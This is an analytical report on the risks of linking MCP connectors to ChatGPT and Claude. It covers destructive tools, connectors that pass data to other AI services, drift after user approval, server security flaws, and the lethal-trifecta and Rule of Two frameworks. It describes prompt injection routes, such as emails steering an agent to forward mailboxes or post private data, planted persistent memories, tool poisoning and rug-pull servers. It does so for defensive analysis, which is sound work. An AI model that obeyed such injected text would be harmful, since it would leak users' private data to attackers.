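Public servers may also be an early sign of what consumer products will offer. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to Claude and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. Payment tools are therefore worth watching. By Stein's count, the number of public servers with one rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

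### The worst action in each kind of connector

The share of tools that can make changes counts adding a comment the same as sending money. Anthropic's directory doesn't help much to distinguish such actions either, because it groups connectors by industry. For example, Anthropic's *Connect Claude to your favorite apps* puts bioRxiv, which supplies research papers, in the same category as Benchling, which gives access to a laboratory's own experiments and notebooks.

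The table below instead lists, for one connector of each kind, the most harmful single action its known tools allow. Which action is most harmful is a matter of judgement, and the last column is based on how these services normally work.

| Kind | Example | Worst single action | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and calendar | Microsoft 365 | Send an email to an outsider | No, once it arrives |
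| Files | Google Drive | Share a private file with an outsider | Partly; the user can withdraw access but not copies |
| Chat | Slack | Delete messages | Usually not, unless the organisation retains them |
| Code | GitHub | Merge a change into a project's main code | The code, yes; its effects while live, not always |
| Customer records | Attio | Overwrite a customer's details | Yes, if the old details survive somewhere |
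| Payments | Coinbase | Send cryptocurrency | No |
| Health | bioRxiv | Search research papers | Nothing to undo |
| Shopping | Instacart | Fill a basket in the user's account | Yes, until checkout |

The hardest actions to undo are mostly those whose effects leave the user's account. If an agent shares a file and a stranger downloads it, nobody can retrieve that copy. A deleted file is often easier to recover, since Google Drive keeps files in its bin for 30 days and the owner can usually get one back if the tool moved it there instead of erasing it. MCP's labels do not record whether a user can reverse an action, but Stein suggests that future classifications of tools could include reversibility.

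Linking a bank account to ChatGPT differs from the Coinbase example, which is a public MCP server. OpenAI's *Napomene o izdanju* (2026), the Croatian edition of its release notes, describes Finances as a way to understand spending, find savings and make sense of investments. OpenAI extended the feature to Free and Go users in the United States on 2 October. The description doesn't mention moving money, so the immediate danger is that the agent discloses private information or gives bad advice.

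Health connectors vary so much in risk that a single example is more misleading for them than for any other kind. Searching research papers is about as harmless as a tool call gets. A connector to someone's own medical records might also be labelled read-only, but if the agent passed a diagnosis on to the wrong person, the user could not take it back. Stein found some public servers for managing medication, though the medical tools typically did lower-stakes jobs such as processing images rather than authorising prescriptions.

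How much of the shopping an agent does depends on the AI product as well as the connector. According to PYMNTS, a basket that a user builds in Claude syncs to their Instacart account automatically, and Anthropic designed Claude to check with the user before completing a purchase. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) goes further and gives ordering groceries as an example of an action an app can take. After delivery, undoing an order means asking the shop for a refund.

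Some directory entries don't fit in a table of single actions because they accept any command. One is Termalin, a little-known plugin from a single developer, listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Plugins*. It lets ChatGPT run commands on the user's servers, edit their files, install software and query their databases. The owner can limit each connection to reading or to a list of approved commands, and Termalin records every action. With full access, the agent could erase a server, and recovery would depend on whether the owner had a backup. Termalin and bioRxiv each count as one connector, so the total doesn't show how much each one allows an agent to do.

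### Connectors that pass requests to a second AI

A tool that only reads can still send the user's words to companies the user has never dealt with. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged how likely each of their 7,517 tools was to call another AI service. It flagged 386 tools (about 5%) across 189 connectors (39%). In 54 connectors, it flagged at least half of the tools.

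The largest group, with 109 tools, generates text, images or other media. Another 85 search by meaning instead of exact words, and 81 summarise material or answer questions about it. The rest include tools that recommend products, transcribe speech and extract data from documents.

PromptArmor uses both "may" and "highly likely", so the 39% is an estimate. It is probably more reliable for some tools than for others. An image generator almost certainly runs an AI model. A search or recommendation tool might use a small model on the connected company's own computers, and then no additional party would receive the data. Search and recommendation tools make up nearly a third of the flagged tools.

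PromptArmor uses Zoom to show how many companies can receive a request sent through one connector. Suppose a user asks Claude to find the meeting in which a client discussed a price. Claude sends Zoom's search tool a query containing the client's name. Zoom's AI may then pass the query to any of twelve subprocessors, which are outside firms that handle data for Zoom, and may use any of ten families of models to produce the answer. In all, more than a dozen companies could receive part of the request.

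Five of Box's 20 tools use Box's AI to read stored documents and answer questions about them. Box already has the documents, but Claude's call causes an AI model to read them, and that model may belong to another company.

Each company in the chain has its own rules on where it processes data, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on it. Turning off training in Claude's settings doesn't turn it off for Zoom's suppliers. According to OpenAI's directory page for Termalin, the developer's own terms and privacy policy govern what happens to the data it receives. The second model may run in a country that a business's contract rules out. A connector's developer can also replace the model without Claude's user seeing any change.

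This is partly normal for modern software, since someone who uses the AI search in Zoom's own app accepts much the same chain. With an agent, though, the user may not know that the search uses AI, because the tool is just named "Search Meetings". MCP's label for tools that reach external parties does not show whether any of those parties is an AI company.

### What people link and what agents call

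A connector listed in a directory adds nothing to a person's agent until that person links it, and directory counts don't show which connectors people have linked. Anthropic ranks its directory by usage, so it must have data on which connectors people choose, but the ranking shows only their relative popularity. PYMNTS reported that, according to Anthropic, users frequently connect several apps and use them together in one conversation. The statement didn't include a number, so it is unclear whether a typical user has three connectors or thirty.

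People may also link services they didn't look for, because Claude can suggest a connector when a request seems to need one. Every connector in the directory is automatically eligible to be suggested, but for shopping, the user has to name the connector. According to Anthropic, suggestions are on by default, and users can turn them off.

Two people with the same connectors can expose very different information, because the agent has each user's access rights. The same Google Drive connector might give the agent access to a student's essays in one account and a law firm's contracts in another.

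Connectors also stay available after the task they were added for. Wang and colleagues describe how ChatGPT can call a connected app that seems relevant even if the user has not added it to that chat. A connector linked for a single task therefore remains part of the agent's action space months later, even if the agent never calls it again.

About 12% of ChatGPT's tools were destructive in June, but the share of calls that are destructive depends on how often agents call each tool. That share could be much lower than 12% if people mostly ask their agents to find things, and it would be higher for someone who uses an agent to clear out old files. Stein proposes that researchers measure agents' actions in the services where they take effect, such as GitHub and payment systems. For consumer connectors, the AI vendors and the connected companies hold most of the records needed to do this.

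## How connectors change after approval, and how well their servers are secured

Someone who links Dropbox to an agent agrees to let it use one service with a stated set of permission scopes. The connector's developer can still change the tool list, the tool descriptions and the code behind each tool at any time. Scopes are often broad enough to cover actions that no tool offered when the user agreed. Dropbox's files.content.write scope, for example, covers deleting files as well as uploading them, so a developer can add a delete tool later that works with the permission the user has already given.

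Connector drift is any change in a connector's tools, descriptions, permissions or address after a user has approved it. Most drift is ordinary software development, and users generally want their connectors to improve. But a student who linked Google Drive so that an agent could find lecture notes may not want the agent to be able to overwrite them, and may never learn that the connector has changed.

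### Six weeks of changes in the two directories

Between mid-May and the end of June 2026, 931 of the 2,517 connectors that PromptArmor tracked (37%) changed. Developers added 1,686 tools to connectors that were already live, and OpenAI marked 196 of the additions in ChatGPT as destructive. Twenty-one connectors that could previously only read, 16 in ChatGPT and 5 in Claude, gained tools that create, edit or delete content. The two directories held somewhere between 800 and 1,300 read-only connectors during those weeks, so about 2% gained write tools.

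Dropbox's connector changed more than most:

| Dropbox connector | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 8 | 24 |
| Tools that write | 3 | 10 |
| Destructive tools | 0 | 4 |
| Permission scopes | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the model instructions | No | Yes |

The scope figures are less reliable than the tool counts. Dropbox's zero probably means that the connector wasn't advertising its scopes in a form PromptArmor could record. A connector with three write tools needs some permission to use them, and OpenAI had listed seven scopes for its Dropbox app in April. Slack's scopes rose from 1 to 34, possibly for the same reason. Slack, Dropbox and the finance company Brex, which added 16, seem to account for about two-thirds of the 86 new scopes in PromptArmor's log, so the true number of new permissions may be much lower than 86.

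Another 664 tools changed the inputs they accept. If a tool that used to require an email address starts requiring a phone number and a home address, the model may look up those details and send them.

PromptArmor reports one connector change every nine minutes, which would come to about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or between two and three per connector. That average is misleading because 63% of the connectors didn't change at all, while the one for Datadog, a software monitoring service, changed 310 times. The 18 most active connectors accounted for more than a quarter of all changes. Several of these are for widely used work services, including Slack, GitHub, Dropbox and Figma. A typical user's chance of having a connector change is therefore probably higher than 37%, even with only one or two linked.

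### Changing what an agent does without a new permission

A developer can also change an agent's behaviour by rewriting a tool's description, without adding a tool or requesting a scope. The new wording can lead the model to call the tool more often or in different circumstances. PromptArmor counted 1,127 rewritten descriptions. It gives a hypothetical example in which an instruction not to call a tool when data is sensitive is replaced with an instruction to call it every time. PromptArmor doesn't report how many of the rewrites had an effect like that.

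Many developers probably just want the model to recognise their tools. On OpenAI's forum, in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, one developer asks about rewriting descriptions "to improve the hook" so that ChatGPT will recognise the tools more easily. This is a normal commercial aim, but if it works, ChatGPT sends more of its users' requests to the developer's company.

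Server-supplied instructions apply to a whole connector rather than a single tool. ChatGPT began reading them in May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, which describes them as guidance on constraints and multi-tool workflows. PromptArmor found no connectors supplying them in early May and 283 by the end of June. Some of the developers of these connectors may already have been sending the same text to other agents, so the number partly reflects OpenAI's decision to start reading it.

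Most connectors use the instructions to help the agent work with their own tools. But the text enters the same context as everything else the model reads, so it can also affect what the agent does with other services. One connector, Aleph, instructs the agent to call a feedback tool whenever a result is wrong or incomplete. This could help Aleph fix bugs, but it could also send Aleph some of the data the user was working on, without the user having asked to report anything.

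Since 24 November 2026, MCP servers have also been able to supply skills to Claude. The feature is in public beta and on by default for Pro, Max and Ultra subscribers, while Team plans need an administrator to enable it. One example in Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) is Shopify, whose skills help Claude design and update a merchant's whole online store. Anthropic presents the feature as convenient because "skills update with the server" and users have nothing separate to install. Microsoft (2026) makes the same case for its own agent framework, where a developer can update a skill without redeploying the agents that use it. However, this also means that an agent's instructions may change within days without the user being asked to accept an update.

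According to *Skills Over MCP* (Jones, 2026), the client first loads a catalogue of the names and short descriptions of such skills. If one matches the task, the model fetches its full instructions. Jones, a vice-president at the Agentic AI Foundation, reported that in early experiments models often ignored the skills and called the tools directly. Adding a server instruction to read the skill first helped, though less so as the context grew. Developers therefore have a reason to use server instructions and skills together.

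Jones asked in June whether clients should trust a server's skills automatically, and whether administrators should be able to approve them or pin them to one version. The specification now covers part of this. Under it, clients should treat skill content as untrusted and should not run commands embedded in a skill without specific approval, according to Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to services. The specification also provides each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. A client that keeps the old hash can detect that a file has changed, but the hash alone doesn't show whether the change is harmless.

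How a developer delivers a skill also affects who checks it. When a developer updates a plugin in Claude's directory, Anthropic repeats the security scan it ran on the original submission. But if an MCP server supplies the skill, the skill can change without any new plugin files for Anthropic to scan.

### How ChatGPT and Claude handle changes

When a server's permissions or scopes change, ChatGPT stops the call and asks the user to sign in again, according to OpenAI's security whitepaper. The passage is about custom connectors, but directory connectors should need fresh consent too, because a token from any service normally keeps the scopes it was issued with. This protects users when a connector requests access they never granted, but not against new tools that work within the old scopes, rewritten descriptions or new server instructions, which were far more common in PromptArmor's log.

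OpenAI has separate checks for changes to tools, and it relaxed them during 2026. In the spring, its rules locked tool names and descriptions once an app was published, and developers had to resubmit the app to change them, according to a developer who quoted the rules in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. The rule was still in force in August, when jbrodriguez asked on OpenAI's forum why a small edit to a description had not appeared (*How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was using a reviewed snapshot.

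By November OpenAI was scanning each server daily and putting eligible changes live once they passed automated checks. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* explains that if the checks flag a new description, ChatGPT keeps using the old one. A flagged new tool stays unavailable until OpenAI approves it. These checks may stop a deceptive description, but they don't give users a say in whether the agent gets a new tool. PromptArmor's study took place under the older rule, so most of the tool changes it logged in ChatGPT had presumably passed a review. Developers can now publish changes with less effort, so connectors may change faster now than they did during the study.

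Anthropic lets developers change a connector's tools without resubmitting it. In July, it wrote in its documentation that an MCP server was "a live API", that there was no scheduled re-review, and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. It has since reworded that documentation. A reviewer does have to approve edits to the tool names on the connector's directory page, so that page can list old names after the server's tools have changed.

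Claude is stricter about changes to a connector's address. If a provider changes the address in its directory listing, existing users stay connected to the original one until they remove the connector and add it again, according to Anthropic. This prevents an edited listing from redirecting them, but it doesn't protect them if the developer sells the business or an attacker takes over the server at the original address.

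The table sets these rules against the changes in PromptArmor's log.

| Change | Count in six weeks | ChatGPT's current rule | Claude's current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tool on a live connector | 1,686 | Live after automated checks | Live when the developer deploys it |
| Rewritten tool description | 1,127 | Live after automated checks | Live when the developer deploys it |
| New permission scope | 86 | User signs in again | MCP's rules tell the client to ask the user |
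| New server address | 50 | Developer has to contact OpenAI | Existing users stay on the old address |
| New code behind the same tool | Unknown | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

Companies can get more control over changes to custom connectors. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT uses a "frozen" snapshot of a custom connector's tools and their inputs in business workspaces. Later changes have no effect until an administrator reviews and publishes them. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new actions start switched off, and ChatGPT shows what has changed in existing ones. Custom connectors, which OpenAI doesn't vet, therefore get stricter change control than the ones in its directory. However, OpenAI doesn't alert administrators when a connector needs another review.

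When an administrator enables all read and write actions for an ordinary app, a default setting also turns on any actions the developer adds later. The administrator can change it to allow only new read actions, or no new actions.

Individual users mostly have to rely on approval prompts. Since June they have been able to set ChatGPT's apps to ask for approval every time, before any change, or only before important changes. Someone who chooses to approve every change should see a prompt the first time ChatGPT tries to use a new delete tool. The same setting wouldn't trigger a prompt for a read-only tool that had been changed to request more personal details.

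A snapshot also doesn't stop a tool's behaviour from changing, because ChatGPT's calls go to the live server even if its copy of the tool list is months old. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers and compared the answers with those from the first day. In every repeat from day 22 onwards, the same seven tools behaved differently, although the recorded version of each server was unchanged. The test was small, and a different answer isn't necessarily harmful, but the result suggests that checking version numbers isn't enough to detect such changes. *ProbeID* also simulated a "rug pull", in which a server turns harmful after gaining users' trust. A check that compared the server's answers with earlier ones reduced corrupted answers from 6.3% of calls to 1.7%.

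### Drift in the open registries

Most academic measurements cover open registries, where almost anyone can publish an MCP server and developers go to find one. For the largest study of drift, *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers listed in the official MCP registry in August 2026, along with their version histories. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed the description, software packages or address they advertised. These servers made up about 21% of the whole registry. The method could not detect changes in servers with only one version.

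Kraishan classes 41% of the multi-version servers as having changed "silently", meaning that their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Most of these cases are new descriptions, and even a corrected typo counts. The descriptions are public blurbs of at most 100 characters, not the text a model uses to choose a tool. The registry doesn't record tools, so the study would have missed nearly everything that happened to Dropbox's connector.

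More worryingly, the remote addresses of 370 servers moved to a different host while the servers' names stayed the same. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations. But neither the registry nor an agent that has already installed the server can distinguish a migration from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify the user of either.

Among the servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days. Many developers probably fix their entry within hours of publishing it, before most users arrive. Kraishan goes too far in concluding that a typical user's review at installation describes a server that had already changed the same day, because the delay is measured from publication, not installation.

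*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) compared 120 snapshots of the same registry, covering 19,099 servers, over 89 days from the end of April to late July. Only 11.9% of the entries present at the start of a 30-day period changed during it, and about 19% changed over the full 89 days. Three-quarters of the servers observed for long enough never changed, while the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), a separate study of the registry, reports from Bharti's data that only 8.6% of servers ever had their descriptions rewritten.

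Bharti runs a scanner that checks registry descriptions, and so has an interest in the subject, but the results make drift look less common than a simple calculation would. On a median day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 36%.

The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers kept changing. PromptArmor's figure of one change every nine minutes is also easy to misread as a different server changing each time.

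*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tracked changes to the tools themselves across successive server releases. By the latest release, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. This is a much higher rate of change than the registry's descriptions suggest, though the servers' release histories covered different lengths of time.

### How well the servers are secured

Even a server that never changes may be easy to attack. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the registry's servers and searched it for 31 patterns associated with security weaknesses. The search flagged 11.1% of the servers for at least one serious weakness. Kraishan then checked 294 findings by hand and judged only 56% real. Multiplying the observed rate for each weakness by the share of findings judged real lowers the total for serious weaknesses to about 7.6%.

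Most of that total comes from settings that leave a server open to the network, such as disabled authentication. Kraishan's adjusted estimate for these is 6.8%. The rate for command injection, a flaw that lets an attacker run their own commands on the server, falls from 1.1% to 0.2% after the same adjustment. (One person did all the checking, so these corrections are themselves uncertain.)

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested live servers instead of reading code. In July 2026 Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414, and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Of the tested servers, 92% didn't use OAuth to sign users in. Some servers don't need a sign-in because they have no accounts to protect, such as those that provide public weather data, and a search for servers open to the internet will naturally find many without one. The more alarming finding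 is that 687 tools offered to run commands on the server's computer with no access control.

Many of these servers were also short-lived. Padilla found that 41.6% of the 464 servers confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. Padilla attributes these losses to developers who deploy quickly and skip security reviews, but some may have been student projects or free trials that ended. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, the share of working remote servers fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks.

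Abandoned servers become a security problem if somebody else can claim their names or links. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, surveyed 67,057 servers across six public registries and found conditions that would allow this. They also found that setup examples on one registry could expose the owner's access token, which an attacker could use to alter an otherwise harmless server. They identified 833 servers with exploitable flaws, about 1% of the survey, but they only checked the code of servers from four of the registries, so the true share is probably higher. The data date from mid-2025, before the official registry opened.

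The count of flaws depends heavily on the method. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace how data moves through the code of 10,121 servers, and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws. The researchers tested 150 of the reports in an isolated environment and confirmed 124. But one server can have many reports, so the total doesn't show what share of servers are unsafe. Nearly a third of the reports involved several tools on the same server. For example, one tool may block a dangerous command while another can be used to get around the block. A reviewer who checks each tool separately would miss these flaws.

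These studies found much more carelessness than malice. Kraishan searched 14,353 servers for "tool poisoning", which means hidden instructions to the model in a tool's description, and found none. Li and Gao found 18 servers with suspicious or vulnerable descriptions. Openly malicious descriptions seem to be rare, though a pattern search can miss disguised instructions and a harmless server can turn harmful later.

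A server's popularity is a poor guide to its security. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks, and the number of weaknesses in its code. Serious findings were less common in the most popular tenth of servers (7.5%) and most common in the second-least popular tenth (18.6%), but there was no steady trend between them. Silent changes were a better warning sign. Servers with them had about three times the odds of a serious finding, perhaps because developers who are lax about releases also tend to be lax about security.

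### How far this applies to the reviewed directories

None of these security studies sampled Claude's or ChatGPT's directory. Half the servers in Kraishan's scan had no more than one star, and many were probably one person's experiment. Slack's and Dropbox's connectors come from companies with paying customers and usually a security team, and they need some form of sign-in to reach a private account. Padilla's 92% is therefore very weak evidence about the connectors most consumers link. Kraishan's 7.6% is probably too high for them, though inclusion in a directory doesn't prove that a connector is secure. Anthropic's documentation says that "verification isn't a security audit".

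The findings on drift carry over better because connectors in both places run on servers that their developers can update at will. PromptArmor's 37% over six weeks is well above Bharti's 12% over 30 days, partly because PromptArmor could see tools and Bharti could not. Large companies also have the staff to keep adding features, so a well-maintained connector may drift more than a neglected one.

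Directory connectors also change address. PromptArmor logged 50 such changes in six weeks, about 2% of the connectors it tracked. But ChatGPT and Claude both limit how a new address in a listing can affect existing users, while an agent that follows the open registry has no such protection.

The results for open registries apply most directly to people who add custom connectors. Someone who finds a server in a public registry and pastes its address into Claude may be using a server that Kraishan or Padilla tested, and Anthropic hasn't reviewed it. Developers do this more than most people, and they often run the server on their own computer, where a flaw can expose files that a cloud connector wouldn't reach.

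## Why connections combine: the theory

A connector that never changes and has no flaw in its code can still contribute to a leak. In the invoice errand, the mail connector reads messages that outsiders wrote, and the Slack connector posts to the team. A reviewer could check each thoroughly and find nothing wrong. But once the user links both to one agent, a sentence in a stranger's email can influence what the team reads, and private information from the mailbox can end up in a Slack channel.

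### Counting the paths

A data flow is a path from a source that the agent reads to a sink, security researchers' term for a place where the agent can write or send data. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is an experiment on agents with several MCP servers. It counts a flow when an agent picks up a secret in one step and later moves it across a trust boundary, such as the one between two services, even though each step is harmless by itself.

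Flows can carry influence as well as data. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe every attack on an agent as an untrusted source paired with a dangerous sink, a framing they credit to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). The source could be an attacker's email or a file that is merely out of date. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) examines flows in both directions through MCP servers. Outside input can reach a powerful operation on the server, and the server's private data can leave through a tool's result. The paper assumes everyone who built the system is honest, so the risk it describes doesn't require a malicious connector.

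If n connectors can each read and write, each one can be the source for the n − 1 others. That makes n(n − 1) flows between different services:

- 3 connectors: 3 × 2 = 6 flows
- 10 connectors: 10 × 9 = 90 flows

The number of connectors has roughly tripled, but the number of flows is 15 times as large. Each new connector adds more flows than the one before. The third adds 4, and the tenth adds 18.

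Real sets of connectors usually have fewer flows, because many connectors can't write. The number of flows is the number of connectors that read times the number that write, minus the number that do both, because flows from a service to itself are excluded. For example, ten connectors that all read, five of which also write, have 10 × 5 − 5 = 45 flows.

Counting only write tools misses some sinks, though. A read-only connector can also be a sink for leaked data, because its service receives whatever the model puts in a search query.

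The formula also leaves out longer chains, such as an attack that arrives through one service, collects data from another and sends it out through a third. Three connectors allow 6 such chains, and ten allow 10 × 9 × 8 = 720. It leaves out inference as well. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, includes working out private facts from sources that are each innocuous. For example, a calendar with a weekly appointment at a certain address and a bank account with payments to a certain pharmacy could together reveal a diagnosis that neither contains, even if both connectors are read-only.

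The invoice errand links four services, so it has 12 possible flows. It needs the three that run from the mailbox to the file store, the budget sheet and Slack. The other nine stay open while the agent works, including one from the file store to outgoing mail.

### The lethal trifecta

Most of these flows are of little use to an attacker who wants to steal data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who gets text in front of an agent with all three may be able to make it fetch the data and send it out. If one is missing, the attacker has nothing to steal, no way to give the instruction, or no way to receive the data.

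Willison defines each part broadly. A mailbox is a source of untrusted content because anyone can send mail to it. Any tool that makes a web request, loads an image or shows the user a link to click can be an exit, since the web address can contain the stolen text. This makes it hard to list every exit an agent has.

Willison's best argument about connectors is that vendors can't always fix the problem. He lists more than a dozen products in which people had demonstrated this kind of theft, and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. A vendor can do that in a product whose tools it controls. But MCP encourages users to mix tools from different companies, and adding a connector may open a new route that the agent's vendor never considered. Willison says users then have to avoid the combination themselves. He distrusts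 products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying.

The rule says nothing about an agent that deletes files or pays the wrong person, because neither requires sending private data out.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers some of that damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

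- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" includes deleting, paying and overwriting. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run unsupervised. At a minimum, a person has to approve its actions or the developer has to provide another reliable check.

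Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary email assistant that reads new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. A spam email could contain instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, or remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data. The developer could also limit C by letting the assistant send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

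The rule doesn't limit the number of connectors. A person with twenty can follow it if each session uses only a few in a combination the rule allows, while a mail connector alone can be enough to break it.

An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. It can't switch back, because by then the context may contain an attacker's text. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) similarly recommends splitting work so that each sub-task blocks at least one part of the trifecta. In the invoice errand, one session could read the email and pass on only the amount and the file. A separate session that never saw the message could update the budget and post to Slack. This works if the first session passes on something narrow, like a number, because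 a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instruction.

An attack can also affect later sessions. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes a test in which an email planted a false memory that continued to influence the agent in later sessions.

Soon after Meta published the rule, Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025) pointed out a gap in it. Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. For instance, an agent that reads web pages and edits a club's public noticeboard could be tricked into posting a scam link there. Willison adds that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that follows it can still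 fail when a user blindly confirms a warning.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, write to the compiler's own directory so that it could save usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file.

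The compiler let users name a file for its debugging output, and one user typed the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The debugging output therefore overwrote the company's billing records.

Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose. Foreseeing this would have required re-examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The same can happen with connectors. An agent that summarises web pages may be harmless for months, then become a way to steal email when its user links a mailbox, even though the summarising has not changed.

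Hardy's explanation was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would then have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and couldn't have given it one for the billing file unless they already had one.

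An agent with ten connectors has at least ten grants of authority, all from the same user. The client attaches the user's token to a call even if an email prompted it, so the email's author benefits from rights that only the user has. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that agents will make confused deputies more common and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

For the invoice errand, the agent would receive access to only one message, one folder, one sheet and one Slack channel. Somebody has to decide what the request needs, preferably before the agent reads anything untrusted, and this is easy for an invoice but much harder for "sort out my week". Even then, an agent with a capability for the right channel could post the wrong text in it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed the first formal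 definition, for programming languages, of freedom from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, the requirement that untrusted input must not influence trusted operations. A language model breaks this requirement when it follows an instruction in an email.

The three ideas would change the invoice errand in different ways:

| Idea | What it forbids | The invoice errand under this rule | Harm it still allows |
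|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Private data, untrusted content and an exit in one agent | An agent that has read the email and can search the mailbox has no way to send anything out | Deleting or overwriting the user's data |
| Rule of Two | Properties A, B and C in one session without supervision | The user approves the saved file, the budget change and the Slack message | The agent's own mistakes; careless approvals |
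| Confused deputy | Using one party's authority to carry out another's request | The agent can reach only the four items that the task needs | Misuse of those four items |

### How often one server has everything

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, measured how the parts of the trifecta are spread across real MCP servers. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from three public lists. A language model sorted the tools by the abilities listed in their descriptions, and three reviewers corrected its choices, leaving 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then had an agent run these tools and confirmed the risky ability in 1,062.

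| What the server can do | Servers | Share of all 1,360 | Servers with only this ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take in outside content | 128 | 9.4% | 121 |
| Reach private data | 155 | 11.4% | 149 |
| Send data out | 96 | 7.1% | 89 |
| All three | 2 | 0.1% | – |

Nearly three-quarters of the servers had none of these abilities. The true share of servers with each ability is probably higher than reported, because the researchers counted only what they could confirm by running the tools. About 30% of the servers needed a hard-to-get account with an outside service, such as one that required a credit card. Servers that require a login are also more likely to give access to private data.

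Most of the risky servers were specialised. If the abilities were spread at random, about 15 servers would both take in outside content and reach private data, but only 4 did. So someone who checked these servers one at a time for the full trifecta would pass all but two of them, even though many servers supply each part.

A simple calculation shows how quickly the parts come together. Suppose a user picks n servers at random from this collection. The chance that at least one takes in outside content is 1 − (1 − 128/1360)ⁿ, and the other two abilities work the same way. If the three chances are independent, the chance that the set has everything is their product:

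P(n) = [1 − (1 − 128/1360)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − 155/1360)ⁿ] × [1 − (1 − 96/1360)ⁿ]

For ten servers, this gives a chance of 0.63 × 0.70 × 0.52, or about 23%, and for twenty, 0.86 × 0.91 × 0.77, or about 60%. (Counting only the servers with a single ability gives 20% and 57%, but leaves out those with two or three.) Five servers have about a 5% chance, so doubling from five to ten more than quadruples the chance. The chance rises steeply at first because a set needs all three abilities, and levels off once most sets have them.

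The assumption of independence makes little difference. With the overlaps that Zhao and colleagues found, the chance is 21% for ten servers and 60% for twenty. The assumption of random choice matters more, because people link the services they use. These often include a mailbox, which can supply all three parts by itself, so for these people the chance is already 100% with one connector. Someone who links ten scientific databases, on the other hand, might have no private data in the set. The calculation also covers only servers that people install on their own computers, and it ignores whatever the agent has built in, such as web search. The 23% therefore only shows how a combination that is very rare in single servers can become common in sets of them, and is not an estimate of how many ChatGPT or Claude users are exposed.

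### When another connector adds little

The number of connectors is probably a weak measure of risk, because a single connector can be enough for an attack. A mailbox is the most obvious example, since it brings in text from strangers, holds private data and can send messages to anyone. Zhao and colleagues built one of their test attacks entirely from the tools of a single Microsoft 365 server. The attack used these tools to read a malicious email, list older messages and send them out, and it worked in 3 of 10 attempts. Willison gives GitHub's MCP server as another example, because it could read public posts, open private code and publish changes.

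A set of connectors becomes unsafe once it has the whole trifecta. Connectors added after that can bring in more data worth stealing and other ways to send it out, but the set was already unsafe. A person with one mailbox is at greater risk than a person with ten read-only reference libraries, so counting connectors would rank them in the wrong order.

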